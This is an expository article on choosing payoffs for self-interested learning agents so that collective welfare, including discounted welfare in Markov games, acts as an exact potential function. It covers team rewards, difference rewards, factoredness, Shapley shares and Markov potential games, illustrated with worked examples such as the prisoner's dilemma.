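# Using discounted collective welfare as a potential function for self-interested learners

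## Games, learners and potential functions

Using collective welfare as a potential function is a method of setting payoffs in a system of many agents, each of which learns to raise its own payoff. The designer has one objective for the whole system, such as the traffic a network carries or the fish a lake yields over many years. The designer chooses the payoffs so that when one agent changes its behaviour and the others don't, that agent's payoff and the objective change by exactly the same amount. This makes the objective a "potential function" of the game. In a system that runs over time, the objective is a discounted sum, in which later results count for less than earlier ones.

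The method takes its notions of potential and equilibrium from game theory and its agents from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a number after each, and shifts towards the actions that brought higher numbers. The agents are "self-interested" only in the sense that each agent's learning rule responds just to that agent's own payoff.

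### One-shot games

The simplest game has a finite set of agents, numbered i = 1 to n. Each agent i picks an action aᵢ from a finite list, and all the agents pick at the same time. Their choices together form the joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ). A payoff function uᵢ assigns agent i a number uᵢ(a), which depends on everyone's actions. The symbol a₋ᵢ stands for the actions of everyone except agent i.

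In the prisoner's dilemma, the standard small example, two agents each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), a monograph that translates between the vocabularies of game theory and reinforcement learning, uses these payoffs throughout.

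A unilateral deviation is a change of action by one agent while all the others keep theirs. A Nash equilibrium is a joint action from which no agent gains by a unilateral deviation. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting yields a payoff of 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. An ε-equilibrium relaxes the condition by allowing each agent to gain up to ε from a unilateral deviation. Mutual cooperation is an ε-equilibrium for ε = 2, since either agent would gain 2 by defecting.

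Agents may also randomise. A policy πᵢ gives the probability with which agent i takes each action, and agents then compare average payoffs. An equilibrium in which no agent randomises is called pure, and some games have none. In matching pennies, two agents each show heads or tails. One wins a point from the other if the coins match and loses a point if they differ. The loser would always have done better by switching, so there is no pure equilibrium. In the only equilibrium, both agents choose heads or tails with equal probability.

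Welfare, written W, is the quantity the designer wants to be high. It is often the sum of the payoffs, but need not be. In the prisoner's dilemma the sum is 6 under mutual cooperation, 5 when one agent defects and 2 when both do. The price of anarchy is welfare at the worst equilibrium divided by the best achievable welfare, which for this game is 2/6, or one third. A value of 1 means that even the worst equilibrium achieves the best welfare. For games defined by costs, the ratio is the worst equilibrium cost over the lowest achievable cost, so values above 1 indicate a loss. Garrido-Merchán, who credits the idea to Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou in 1999, inverts the welfare ratio, as many authors do, which gives 3 for this game.

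### Games with a changing state

In most systems of practical interest, each choice changes the conditions for later ones. Fish caught this year do not breed next year, and a packet sent down a busy link lengthens the queue for the packets behind it. A Markov game models this by adding a state, s. At each step the agents see the state and choose a joint action a, and agent i receives a payoff rᵢ(s, a). The next state s′ is then drawn with probability P(s′ | s, a), which depends only on the current state and joint action.

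Game theorists call the same object a stochastic game. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953, and *Stochastic games* (Solan and Vieille, 2015) describes it as the first general dynamic model of a game. Littman (1994) brought it into reinforcement learning in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Until then, the usual model had one adaptive agent and treated any others as part of its environment, with fixed behaviour. Littman's algorithm covered only two agents with directly opposed goals, but the framework allows any mixture of interests, including a common objective.

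A policy πᵢ(aᵢ | s) now gives agent i's probabilities for each action in each state, and π without a subscript stands for everybody's policies together. Agent i's long-run payoff is

Vᵢ(π) = E[ rᵢ(s₀, a₀) + γ rᵢ(s₁, a₁) + γ² rᵢ(s₂, a₂) + … ],

where E is the average over chance and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a payoff of 1 that lies ten steps ahead counts for about 0.35 today, and a payoff of 1 at every step for ever adds up to 10. Welfare takes the same form. If w(s, a) is the collective result of a single step, then W(π) is the expected discounted sum of w. A unilateral deviation becomes a switch by one agent to a different policy, and the definition of Nash equilibrium carries over with policies in place of actions.

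The state matters because an agent's choice affects both its immediate payoff and where the system goes next. Garrido-Merchán gives a simple example in which neither agent receives anything at the current step. Two agents each choose 0 or 1. If both choose 0, the system moves to a state worth 10 to the first agent and nothing to the second. Any other combination leads to a state worth nothing to the first and 10 to the second. At γ = 0.9, the agents are competing for a discounted payoff of 9, and their interests are completely opposed, though a table of immediate payoffs would show only zeros. A potential function for a Markov game has to track these delayed effects too. Games that have a potential function for long-run payoffs are called Markov potential games, and they are a narrower class than a reader might expect from the one-shot theory.

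An independent learner treats the other agents as part of its environment. Garrido-Merchán points out that this is exactly right only while the others keep their policies fixed. When they are learning too, the best policy for each agent keeps changing as the others update theirs. A potential function is attractive partly because it gives these changes a common direction.

### What a potential function is

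An exact potential function is a single function Φ of the joint action such that, for every agent i, every choice a₋ᵢ by the others and every pair of actions aᵢ and aᵢ′,

uᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) = Φ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) − Φ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ).

The left side is agent i's gain from deviating, and the right side is the change in Φ. The same Φ must work for every agent, though none of them needs to know it exists. The equation constrains changes in payoffs, not their levels, and does not include a deviation's effect on other agents.

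Every finite game with a potential function Φ has at least one pure Nash equilibrium. Because the game is finite, Φ takes finitely many values, so some joint action maximizes it. No agent can raise Φ by deviating alone from that joint action, so no agent can raise its own payoff by doing so, and the joint action is a pure Nash equilibrium.

The other consequence is that agents reach a pure equilibrium if they take turns, in any order, and each moves only when the move raises its own payoff. Every such move raises Φ by as much as it raises the mover's payoff, so the agents can never return to a joint action they have left. Since there are only finitely many joint actions, the process must stop, and it can stop only where no agent has an improving move, which is a pure equilibrium. Game theorists call this the finite improvement property. Matching pennies lacks it, because the loser always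 gains 2 by switching, and four switches bring the two agents back to where they started. A potential for this game would have to rise by 8 over those four switches and also end at its original value, which is impossible.

That argument depends on the agents taking turns. Garrido-Merchán works through a game in which two agents each choose 0 or 1. With the first agent's choice written first, the payoffs are 2,2 at (0,0), 4,4 at (0,1), 5,4 at (1,0) and 1,0 at (1,1). The game has an exact potential, with values 0, 2, 3 and −1 in the same order. From (0,0), either agent gains by switching alone, and that switch reaches an equilibrium. If both switch at once, they reach (1,1), the worst outcome for both, and both then want to switch back. Two agents that always respond simultaneously to each other's last move will therefore alternate between (0,0) and (1,1) forever.

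In the same game, where play ends depends on which agent happens to move first. If the first agent does, play ends at (1,0) with a total payoff of 9, and if the second does, it ends at (0,1) with 8. Neither agent can raise Φ from either outcome by changing only its own action, but Φ is highest at (1,0). The price of anarchy depends on which equilibria are counted. It is 8/9 for pure equilibria alone, but roughly 0.63 if we include the equilibrium in which both agents randomise, where the average total payoff is about 5.7.

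An ordinal potential only requires that when an agent deviates, its payoff and Φ change in the same direction, though the sizes of the changes may differ. The stopping argument still holds because it uses only the direction. If the two changes are equal for every joint action, their averages are also equal when agents randomise or the next state is uncertain. But changes that only agree in sign can have averages with opposite signs. A designer whose objective is an expected discounted sum therefore has a strong reason to want an exact potential.

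### The prisoner's dilemma has a potential, and it points the wrong way

We can find a potential Φ for the prisoner's dilemma by setting it to 0 at mutual cooperation and adding each agent's gain as it switches to defection. An agent that defects against a cooperator raises its payoff from 3 to 5, a gain of 2, so Φ is 2 wherever exactly one agent defects. If the other agent then defects too, its payoff rises from 0 to 1, a gain of 1, so Φ is 3 at mutual defection. The potential is exact because these values are the same whichever agent defects first.

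| Outcome | Payoffs | Potential Φ | Welfare (sum of payoffs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Only the first defects | 5, 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Only the second defects | 0, 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 3 | 2 |

The match holds for random policies too. If the first agent cooperates half the time and the second a quarter of the time, the first agent's average payoff is 1.375 and the average of Φ is 2.125. If the first agent switches to always cooperating, both averages fall by 0.625, to 0.75 and 1.5 respectively.

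This game is well-behaved by every standard of the previous section. It has a pure equilibrium, and agents that improve one at a time will reach it in at most two moves. But that equilibrium is mutual defection, where the potential is highest and welfare is lowest. The first agent to defect gains 2 and lowers the other's payoff by 3. The second gains 1 and lowers the other's payoff by 4, but Φ counts only the gains. Better learners would just reach mutual defection sooner.

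Showing that a game is a potential game therefore proves that improvement stops, but not that it stops at a good outcome. The designer has to make welfare itself the potential. The crudest way to do this here is to give each agent the total payoff, which is 6 if both cooperate, 5 if one defects and 2 if both defect. Defecting now lowers an agent's payoff from 6 to 5 against a cooperator and from 5 to 2 against a defector. Mutual cooperation becomes the only equilibrium, and one-at-a-time improvement, which previously lowered welfare, now raises it.

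It is not enough to require that any change that raises everyone's payoff also raises welfare. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer warn in *General Principles of Learning-Based Multi-Agent Systems* that a system can satisfy this condition and still move quickly to a minimum of the collective objective. The original prisoner's dilemma is an example. Welfare there is the sum of the payoffs, so any change that benefits both agents raises it, but the learners still end at 2. They do so because each responds to what it can gain alone, while the condition concerns changes that everyone makes together.

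### Where the ideas came from

Potential functions entered game theory through congestion games, which Robert Rosenthal described in 1973. In these games, each agent picks a set of resources, such as the roads along a route, and the delay on each resource depends on how many agents use it. Rosenthal constructed a potential to prove that such games always have a pure equilibrium. For each road, the potential sums the delay per car with one car on the road, with two cars, and so on up to the current number. A driver who joins as the third car adds the third term, which is exactly the delay that driver suffers. If the delay per car equals the number of cars, three cars give a potential of 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 but a total delay of 3 × 3 = 9, so even in these early games the potential differed from collective welfare.

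Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley, who had introduced stochastic games four decades earlier, named potential games and developed their general theory in 1996. They also proved that every finite game with an exact potential is equivalent to some congestion game. In all this work, researchers started with a given game and tried to find out whether it had a potential and what followed if it did.

In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (1999), David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer of NASA's Ames Research Center start from a "world utility" that ranks possible histories of a whole system, and ask which private payoffs would lead reinforcement learners to raise it. They call this an inverse problem, in contrast to the forward problem of predicting what given agents will do. They had in mind systems with little or no central control, such as constellations of satellites, routers in a communication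 network and the parts of a large chemical plant. A discounted sum over time is one special case of their world utility.

Wolpert and Tumer also saw an advantage in designing artificial learners over regulating an economy. A regulator has to add penalties and rewards to the preferences people already have, and may need devices such as auctions to get people to report those preferences honestly. The designer of artificial learners sets the whole payoff, so there are no prior preferences to uncover. This advantage disappears when the agents are people or anything else that already has its own aims.

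The central condition used by Wolpert and colleagues is that a system be "factored", meaning that a change by one unit, which may be a single agent, raises that unit's payoff if and only if it raises world utility. In a one-shot game, this makes world utility an ordinal potential. They recommended a payoff called the "wonderful life utility", now better known as the difference reward, which subtracts from world utility the value it would have had with the agent's behaviour fixed at a default. Their guarantee for this payoff requires that a change by one unit have no effect on the later states of the others. This is a strong requirement in a Markov game, where every agent's action can alter the state that all of them face next.

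## Proofs for one-shot games: payoffs that make welfare the potential

A designer who wants welfare to be an exact potential in a one-shot game has a single family of payoffs to choose from. Agent i's payoff must be

uᵢ(a) = W(a) + dᵢ(a₋ᵢ),

where the extra term dᵢ may be any function of the other agents' actions, and may differ from agent to agent, but does not depend on agent i's own action.

Suppose each agent's payoff has the form uᵢ(a) = W(a) + dᵢ(a₋ᵢ). If agent i switches from aᵢ to aᵢ′ while the others keep their actions, dᵢ(a₋ᵢ) stays the same, so agent i's payoff changes by W(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) − W(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ). W is therefore an exact potential. Conversely, suppose W is an exact potential. Whenever agent i deviates alone, its payoff and W change by the same amount, so uᵢ(a) − W(a) stays the same. This difference therefore depends only on a₋ᵢ, and taking it as dᵢ(a₋ᵢ) gives the required form.

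Yamamoto (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Potential Game Approaches to Wireless Networks*, lists this result among the tests for recognising a potential game and calls dᵢ a "dummy function". *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games* (2016) uses the result as its definition of a potential game, which is the sum of a game in which everyone has the same payoff and a "non-strategic" game in which nobody's payoff depends on their own choice.

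The original prisoner's dilemma has this structure too, but its common function is Φ, the potential from the background section (0, 2, 2 and 3), rather than welfare. Each agent's payoff is Φ plus 3 if the other agent cooperates, or Φ minus 2 if it defects. Welfare can't also be an exact potential for these payoffs, because any two exact potentials of a game differ only by a constant. Their difference stays the same whenever one agent deviates, and single deviations can lead from any joint action to any other. Welfare is 6 more than Φ at mutual cooperation and 1 less at mutual defection, so the designer has to change the payoffs to make welfare a potential.

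Adding a term that depends only on the agent's own action changes the potential. Suppose each agent bears a private cost kᵢ(aᵢ), so that its payoff is W(a) − kᵢ(aᵢ). The game still has an exact potential, but it is now welfare minus the sum of all agents' private costs, rather than welfare alone. Agents with preferences of their own have such terms in their payoffs.

### Choosing the extra term

The simplest choice is dᵢ = 0, the team reward, which pays every agent the whole of welfare. With cᵢ as agent i's default action, the difference reward is

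Dᵢ(a) = W(a) − W(cᵢ, a₋ᵢ).

The subtracted term depends only on the others' actions and on a default the designer fixes in advance, so it is a valid dᵢ for any choice of default.

The difference reward resolves the prisoner's dilemma, as the team reward does. The table gives one agent's payoff in each situation.

| Own action, other's action | Original | Team reward | Difference reward, default defect | Difference reward, default cooperate |
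|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Defect, cooperate | 5 | 5 | 0 | −1 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Defect, defect | 1 | 2 | 0 | −3 |

With defection as the default, a defector gets 0, while a cooperator gets 1 against a cooperator and 3 against a defector, so cooperation is better whatever the other agent does. The payoffs differ a good deal between the three repaired columns, but the gains from cooperating are the same in all three.

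The extra term doesn't affect the gain from a deviation, so it doesn't affect which joint actions are equilibria. *When Smoothness is Not Enough* (2019) uses this to find the price of anarchy for the team reward by calculating it for the difference reward, since the two values are equal. In every case the joint action with the highest welfare is an equilibrium, though not always the only one.

In many systems the natural default is the agent's absence, so the designer compares welfare with what it would have been without the agent. This comparison has a concrete meaning in a wireless example that Yamamoto describes, due to Nie and Comaniciu. Pairs of transmitters and receivers each choose a radio channel, and pairs on the same channel interfere with each other. If each pair minimises only the interference it receives, there may be no pure equilibrium. For example, with three pairs and two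 channels, suppose pair 1 receives 2 units of interference from pair 3 but 1 from pair 2, pair 2 receives 2 from pair 1 but 1 from pair 3, and pair 3 receives 2 from pair 2 but 1 from pair 1. Some two pairs always share a channel, and one of them always gains by switching to the third pair's channel. The channel changes repeat every six steps, while total interference stays at 3.

Nie and Comaniciu instead penalized each pair for both the interference it receives and the interference it causes. This payoff is exactly the difference reward with absence as the default, because removing a pair removes both kinds of interference. The potential is then the negative of total interference. In the three-pair example, both pairs on the shared channel now have a payoff of −3 and would still have −3 after moving, so neither has a reason to keep cycling. If all three start on one channel, total interference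 is 9. The first pair to leave gains 6, and the total falls by the same amount.

In *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, Wolpert and Tumer also proposed subtracting the average welfare over the agent's possible actions instead of the welfare under one default action. They called this the "aristocrat utility". In the prisoner's dilemma, with both actions weighted equally, the payoff against a cooperator is then 0.5 for cooperating and −0.5 for defecting.

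The weights cause a difficulty because they are meant to be the agent's actual probabilities, which shift as the agent learns from the new payoff. If the baseline followed the policy exactly, the agent's average payoff would be zero under every policy, so the agent could not use it to compare policies. The proof therefore applies only while the weights stay fixed during the comparison. *Time-Extended Payoffs for Collectives of Autonomous Agents* (Tumer and Agogino, 2002) describes an approximation that needs less computation, in which the default is an "average" action, such as one third of each of three possible moves. No agent could take such an action, but the reward still works as long as the welfare function gives that action a value.

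### Factoredness: the same direction is enough, until there is chance

Factoredness, Wolpert and Tumer's condition from the background section, asks for less than equality. In symbols, for every agent, every pair of its actions and every fixed a₋ᵢ,

sign[uᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)] = sign[W(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) − W(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)].

They stated it using a percentile they called "intelligence", which is the fraction of an agent's possible actions that would have scored no higher than the one it took, given what the others did. A system is factored if each agent's percentile is the same whether actions are scored by its own payoff or by welfare. The original prisoner's dilemma is not factored. If the other player cooperates, cooperating has a percentile of one half by the agent's own payoff and 1 by welfare.

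Factoredness allows many more payoffs than the exact condition. The payoff can be any increasing function of welfare, and the function can be different for each a₋ᵢ. Wolpert and Tumer compare this to a company that gives its employees stock options, so that whatever is good for the employee is good for the company. The options don't have to pay out in proportion to the company's results.

Factored payoffs are enough for agents that choose definite actions, because welfare is then an ordinal potential. They may not be enough when agents randomise. Suppose an agent's payoff is the square of welfare, which is factored as long as welfare is never negative. Its safe action gives welfare 5 whatever the other agent does. Its risky action gives 9 if the other agent shows heads and 0 if it shows tails. If the other agent shows each with equal probability, the safe action has the higher average welfare,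 5 against 4.5. But the average payoffs are 25 for the safe action and 40.5 for the risky one, so the agent chooses the risky action and lowers expected welfare. Multiplying welfare by a positive constant instead of squaring it would have avoided this, because it preserves the order of averages.

The team and difference rewards both satisfy the exact condition and are therefore factored. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) concludes that factoredness gives no reason to prefer either. The usual argument for the difference reward is that the team reward is noisier, because it also varies with everything the other agents do.

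### Payoffs that add up to welfare

Team rewards sum to n times total welfare, and difference rewards can sum to more or less than total welfare, so neither scheme divides welfare among the agents. This may not matter for artificial learners, since their rewards are only numbers in a computer, but it matters if the payoffs are money or if the designer wants to interpret them as each agent's contribution.

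Garrido-Merchán gives an example with three agents. Agents 1 and 2 each produce 4 alone, and agent 3 produces 1. Agents 1 and 2 together produce 11, either of them with agent 3 produces 8, and all three produce 14. With absence as the default, the difference rewards are 14 − 8 = 6 for each of the first two and 14 − 11 = 3 for the third. They sum to 15, one more than the agents produce together. The sum can also be too small. If either of two agents could do a job worth 10 alone, removing one of them leaves the total at 10, so both difference rewards are 0.

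Usually, no choice of extra terms can make the payoffs sum to W (a property called budget balance) and still keep welfare as the potential. By the characterisation, the n payoffs sum to nW plus all the extra terms. This can equal W only if the welfare function is a sum of n parts, each independent of a different agent's action. With two agents, this means that the effect of one agent's choice on welfare can't depend on what the other does. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating adds 1 to welfare if the other agent cooperates and 3 if the other defects, so no way of dividing the total makes welfare an exact potential.

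If each agent's payoff is its Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, the game still has a potential, but that potential is no longer welfare. An agent's Shapley value is the amount by which welfare rises when it joins the agents already present, averaged over all the orders in which the agents could arrive one at a time. The three-agent example has six orders. Agent 1 adds 4 in the two where it comes first, 7 in the two where it comes second and 6 in the two where it comes last, an average of 5.67. Agent 2 has the same share, agent 3 has 2.67, and the three shares add up to 14.

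The usual setting for such rules is a welfare-sharing game, in which each agent chooses one or more resources, such as the links of a network. Each resource produces an amount of welfare that depends on which agents use it, and a fixed rule divides that amount among those agents. Under Shapley shares, the potential of a resource with the set S of users is

φ(S) = [ W(S) + the sum of φ(S without i) over all i in S ] / |S|,

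starting from zero for no users. For the three-agent example it gives 4, 4 and 1 for the single agents, 9.5 for agents 1 and 2, 6.5 for the other two pairs, and 12.17 for all three. Agent 1's share is 12.17 − 6.5 = 5.67, as before. So a Shapley share is a difference reward after all, but for φ instead of W.

W and φ weight joint output differently. What a pair produces beyond its members' separate output counts in full in W but only half in φ, and output that requires three agents counts for a third in φ. Suppose two agents produce 10 together and nothing apart, and one of them could produce 6 alone elsewhere. Its Shapley share of the joint work is 5, so it leaves, and welfare falls from 10 to 6. Under the difference reward, it would receive 10 for staying and 6 for leaving, so it would stay.

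Splitting output equally can leave a game with no pure equilibrium. For example, two agents each choose between two identical sites. At either site, agent 1 alone produces 0, agent 2 alone produces 3, and both together produce 4. With equal shares, each gets 2 when they are together, so agent 1 prefers to join agent 2, while agent 2 prefers to be alone. As in matching pennies, one of them always wants to move. The Shapley shares of the 4 are 0.5 for agent 1 and 3.5 for agent 2. Both agents then prefer to be together, which also maximizes welfare.

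This failure follows from a theorem proved in *Potential Games are Necessary to Ensure Pure Nash Equilibria* (Gopalakrishnan, Marden and Wierman, 2014). The theorem fixes the resources' welfare functions and covers every game that can be built from them, with any number of resources and any lists of actions. A budget-balanced sharing rule guarantees a pure equilibrium in all these games if and only if it is a generalised weighted Shapley value. Such a rule gives each agent a fixed weight and divides the welfare each group adds in proportion to its members' weights. It may also sort the agents into priority classes, in which case only the group's members from its highest class share that welfare.

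The proof rules out each possible departure from this form by constructing a game in which the departure leaves no equilibrium. For example, a rule must give nothing to agents that contribute nothing, and must divide welfare among the rest as if those agents were absent. Later steps show that any two agents must split gains in the same ratio in every group where they share them. Earlier work had established the result only for one worst-case welfare function. This proof shows that a designer has no more freedom with a less adverse one.

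If the payoffs need not add up to W, the theorem still holds, but it applies to the total distributed instead of W. In the three-agent example, the difference rewards of 6, 6 and 3 are Shapley shares of their total, 15. All these rules produce potential games or a slight variation on them, so a designer who requires a pure equilibrium in every possible game has to stay within that class.

The theorem applies to rules that must guarantee an equilibrium in every possible game. A designer who knows what actions the agents have may be able to use other rules, and Gopalakrishnan and colleagues cite one for a coverage game in which each agent can pick only one resource. The theorem also concerns only whether an equilibrium exists, not how good it is. They report that for some welfare functions with diminishing returns, every budget-balanced rule with positive weights leaves some game whose best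 equilibrium has only half the achievable welfare. Under the difference reward, the best joint action is always an equilibrium, so the best equilibrium achieves the maximum welfare.

The Shapley guarantee can fail when the sum being divided is fixed. *Compensation Design* (Anagnostides, Bhawalkar and colleagues, 2026) studies a platform that splits a fixed budget B among contributors, who each decide whether to take part at a private cost. If the platform divides B in proportion to Shapley shares of the value created, there may be no pure equilibrium. The guarantee doesn't apply because the platform pays out B however much value is created, so the payments are not Shapley shares of the sum paid out. If the platform instead pays each participant B times the fraction of the total value that would be lost without them, a pure equilibrium exists whenever returns diminish, extra contributors never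 reduce the value, and every cost is below B. The value created, multiplied by (1 − cost/B) for each participant, is then an ordinal potential, because a contributor gains by joining exactly when the value with them, times their own factor, exceeds the value without them.

### What the designer has to know

The payoffs differ sharply in how much information they need.

| Payoff | What the designer needs | Potential |
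|---|---|---|
| Team reward | The welfare that actually resulted | W |
| Difference reward | The same, plus the others' actions and the welfare the default would have given | W |
| Aristocrat utility | The others' actions, the agent's action probabilities and the welfare for each of its actions | W, while the probabilities stay fixed |
| Shapley share | The welfare that every possible group of agents would produce | Usually not W |

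The team reward is the only one that needs no counterfactual. The designer can measure the result and send everyone the same number, without a formula for welfare or knowing who did what. A difference reward takes one extra evaluation of welfare per agent. With n agents, each agent's exact Shapley share is an average over 2ⁿ⁻¹ groups, or 524,288 groups for 20 agents, so learning systems usually estimate it from a sample of arrival orders, as Garrido-Merchán notes.

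The counterfactual is sometimes easy to compute because welfare is a sum of local effects. Each radio pair in the wireless example needs only two figures, the interference it receives and the interference it causes, though it has to get the second from its neighbours. In other systems the designer would have to rerun the whole system with one agent's action replaced. Wolpert and Lawson (2001), in *Designing Agent Collectives For Systems With Markovian Dynamics*, found a shortcut for systems whose final state is a linear function of the agents' initial actions. The designer subtracts the agent's contribution from the observed final state and evaluates welfare on what is left.

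The problem has returned with teams of language models, where it is hard to remove one agent without affecting what the others do. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) bases each agent's credit on how the joint result changes when that agent is removed and the others are held fixed. *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) tried this with agents that each describe one region of a scan and another agent that combines their findings into a report. When one description is missing, the combining agent receives an unusual input and may compensate for it. If it does, the measured difference reflects this compensation as well as the missing agent's contribution.

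The characterisation implies that this distortion affects an agent's credit more than its incentives. The report written without the agent's description doesn't depend on what that description contained. If the others' behaviour is fixed, a distorted baseline therefore shifts all of the agent's payoffs by the same amount and doesn't change its best action.

Errors that vary with the agent's own action are more serious. Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *COSAC*, consider teams that act in a fixed order, where later agents see what earlier ones did. Replaying the later steps would require an extra reward evaluation for each alternative action. They instead fit a model of the team's reward to a batch of past results, in its basic form a sum of one term per agent, and compute both sides of the comparison from the model. The credit has no systematic error if the model is exact, but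 otherwise the error can differ between an agent's actions. For example, if such a sum were fitted to welfare in the prisoner's dilemma, with all four outcomes equally common, it would put the welfare gain from cooperating at 2 whatever the opponent does, while the true gains are 1 and 3. The credit would still favor cooperation in that game, but differences in payoff would no longer exactly match differences in welfare.

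## Proofs for games with a changing state: discounted welfare as the potential

Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, give an exact definition of a Markov potential game. Let Vᵢ(s; π) be agent i's long-run payoff when play starts in state s. The game must have a single function Φ(s; π) such that

Vᵢ(s; πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(s; πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = Φ(s; πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Φ(s; πᵢ, π₋ᵢ)

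for every agent i, every start state, every pair of policies for that agent and every choice of policies by the others. The others keep their policies when agent i deviates, but their actions may still change, because the deviation may bring them into different states.

As in one-shot games, the condition holds exactly when each agent's payoff splits into two parts,

Vᵢ(s; π) = Φ(s; π) + Uᵢ(s; π₋ᵢ),

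where Uᵢ doesn't depend on agent i's own policy. A designer who wants discounted welfare as the potential must therefore give each agent a long-run payoff equal to W plus something that the agent cannot influence.

The team reward does this by paying every agent w(s, a), the collective result of the step, at each step. If every agent discounts later payoffs by the same γ that defines welfare, then Vᵢ = W for all of them and Uᵢ = 0. This holds for any number of states and however the agents' actions move the system between them. Discounted welfare is therefore an exact potential, and any set of policies that maximizes it from every start state is an equilibrium.

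Leonardos and colleagues also prove that every Markov potential game has an equilibrium in which no agent randomizes. They start from policies that maximize the potential. If an agent randomizes, they hold the other agents' policies fixed, which leaves that agent with an ordinary single-agent problem. Such problems always have an optimal policy without randomness. Switching to it cannot lower the agent's payoff, and cannot raise it because the potential was already at its maximum. The new policies therefore still maximize the potential. Repeating this for each agent removes all randomness.

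### Matching payoffs at every step is not enough

The team reward is noisy, so a designer might prefer a difference reward and compute it afresh at each step. Agent i would then receive

rᵢ(s, a) = w(s, a) + dᵢ(s, a₋ᵢ),

where dᵢ is minus the welfare that the default action would have produced in that state. In each state taken by itself, w is an exact potential for the immediate payoffs. Over the whole future, however, the agent's payoff is W plus the expected discounted sum of the dᵢ terms. Agent i's action doesn't appear in dᵢ, but it affects which states come later, and dᵢ depends on the state.

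A small example shows the damage. Only one agent's choice matters, and γ = 0.9. The system starts in a good state, where "restrain" yields welfare 1 and keeps the system there. "Take" yields welfare 2 and moves the system to a bad state, where welfare is 0 forever, whatever anyone does. Restraining at every step gives a discounted welfare of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, while taking at the first step gives 2.

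Now suppose the designer uses a step-by-step difference reward with "restrain" as the default action. Taking earns 2 − 1 = 1, restraint earns 1 − 1 = 0, and every action in the bad state earns 0. A learner that maximizes this payoff chooses to take, which raises its own payoff by 1 and lowers welfare by 8.

| Payoff rule | Always restrain | Take | Change from taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team reward (welfare itself) | 10 | 2 | −8 |
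| Step-by-step difference reward, default "restrain" | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Step-by-step difference reward, default "take" | −10 | 0 | +10 |
| Difference between whole futures, default "restrain" | 0 | −8 | −8 |

The subtraction penalizes an agent for being in the good state. An agent that restrains loses 1 at every step, for a total of 10, while an agent that takes loses 1 only once, because wrecking the state also ends the penalty. The choice of default had no effect on incentives in one-shot games, but here a different default makes the error larger.

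The last row of the table repairs the payoff by comparing whole futures. Let cᵢ now stand for a default policy instead of a default action. Agent i's long-run payoff becomes

Dᵢ(π) = W(π) − W(cᵢ, π₋ᵢ).

The subtracted term depends only on the others' policies, so W is an exact potential again. The designer could also spread this reward over the steps. At each step, the agent would receive the actual welfare minus the welfare in the state the system would have been in if the agent had followed the default from the start. If the agent takes, it receives 2 − 1 = 1 at the first step and 0 − 1 = −1 at every later step, for a discounted total of 1 − 9 = −8.

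The comparison has to hold the other agents' policies fixed rather than replay their recorded actions. If the other agents react to the state, their recorded actions already reflect what agent i did. A baseline built from those actions would change with agent i's policy, and the match could fail again.

### A potential in every state, and a potential for the game

The same gap appears in games that nobody has designed. Leonardos and colleagues give two examples in which every state has a potential but the game as a whole has no exact potential.

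A game can have a potential in each state without being a Markov potential game. One example has two states and two agents, A and B. Agent A receives 2 at every step in state 0 and nothing in state 1, and agent B's payoffs are the reverse. Their actions don't affect these immediate payoffs, so a constant serves as the potential in each state. But each agent also picks 0 or 1, and the state stays the same if the picks match and switches if they differ. In state 0, agent A wants to match and agent B wants to differ, and in state 1 each wants the opposite. This is matching pennies played over states. It has no equilibrium without randomness, so it cannot be a Markov potential game.

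The payoffs sum to 2 at every step whatever the agents do, so discounted welfare is 20 under every policy at γ = 0.9. If play starts in state 0 and both agents always pick 0, agent A receives all 20. If B instead picks 1 in state 0 and 0 in state 1, the system moves to state 1 and stays there. B's discounted payoff then rises from 0 to 18, while welfare stays at 20.

The failure can also occur without a conflict over states. In the other example, both agents want to coordinate. Their payoffs, with A's first, are 5 and 2 if both pick 0, −1 and −2 if only A does, −5 and −4 if only B does, and 1 and 4 if neither does. The system stays in this state only if both pick 0. Otherwise it moves to a state where both get zero forever.

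If a game has an exact potential, the movers' gains around any closed loop of single deviations must add up to zero. One such loop starts with both agents picking 0, then A switches, B switches, A switches back and B switches back. In the one-shot version, the gains are −10, 8, −2 and 4, which add up to zero. In the Markov game with γ = 0.9, staying put is worth 50 to A and 20 to B. The gains become −55, 8, −2 and 22, which add up to −27, so no exact potential exists. Leonardos and colleagues point out that the game still has an ordinal potential. The potential of the one-shot version gives the correct direction of every change in long-run payoff, but not its size.

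They also found a Markov potential game in which one state is purely competitive. In that state, the agents play matching pennies, and the winner gains 1 from the loser. The next state offers no choices and pays each agent what the other has just received, multiplied by 1/γ. At γ = 0.9, the winner loses 1.11 there, which discounts to exactly 1 and cancels the original win. The loser's payoffs cancel in the same way. The agents then play a game that, unlike matching pennies, has a potential, until they are returned to matching pennies at random, regardless of their actions. Only this last game affects their long-run payoffs, so its potential, suitably weighted for discounting, is also a potential for the whole Markov game.

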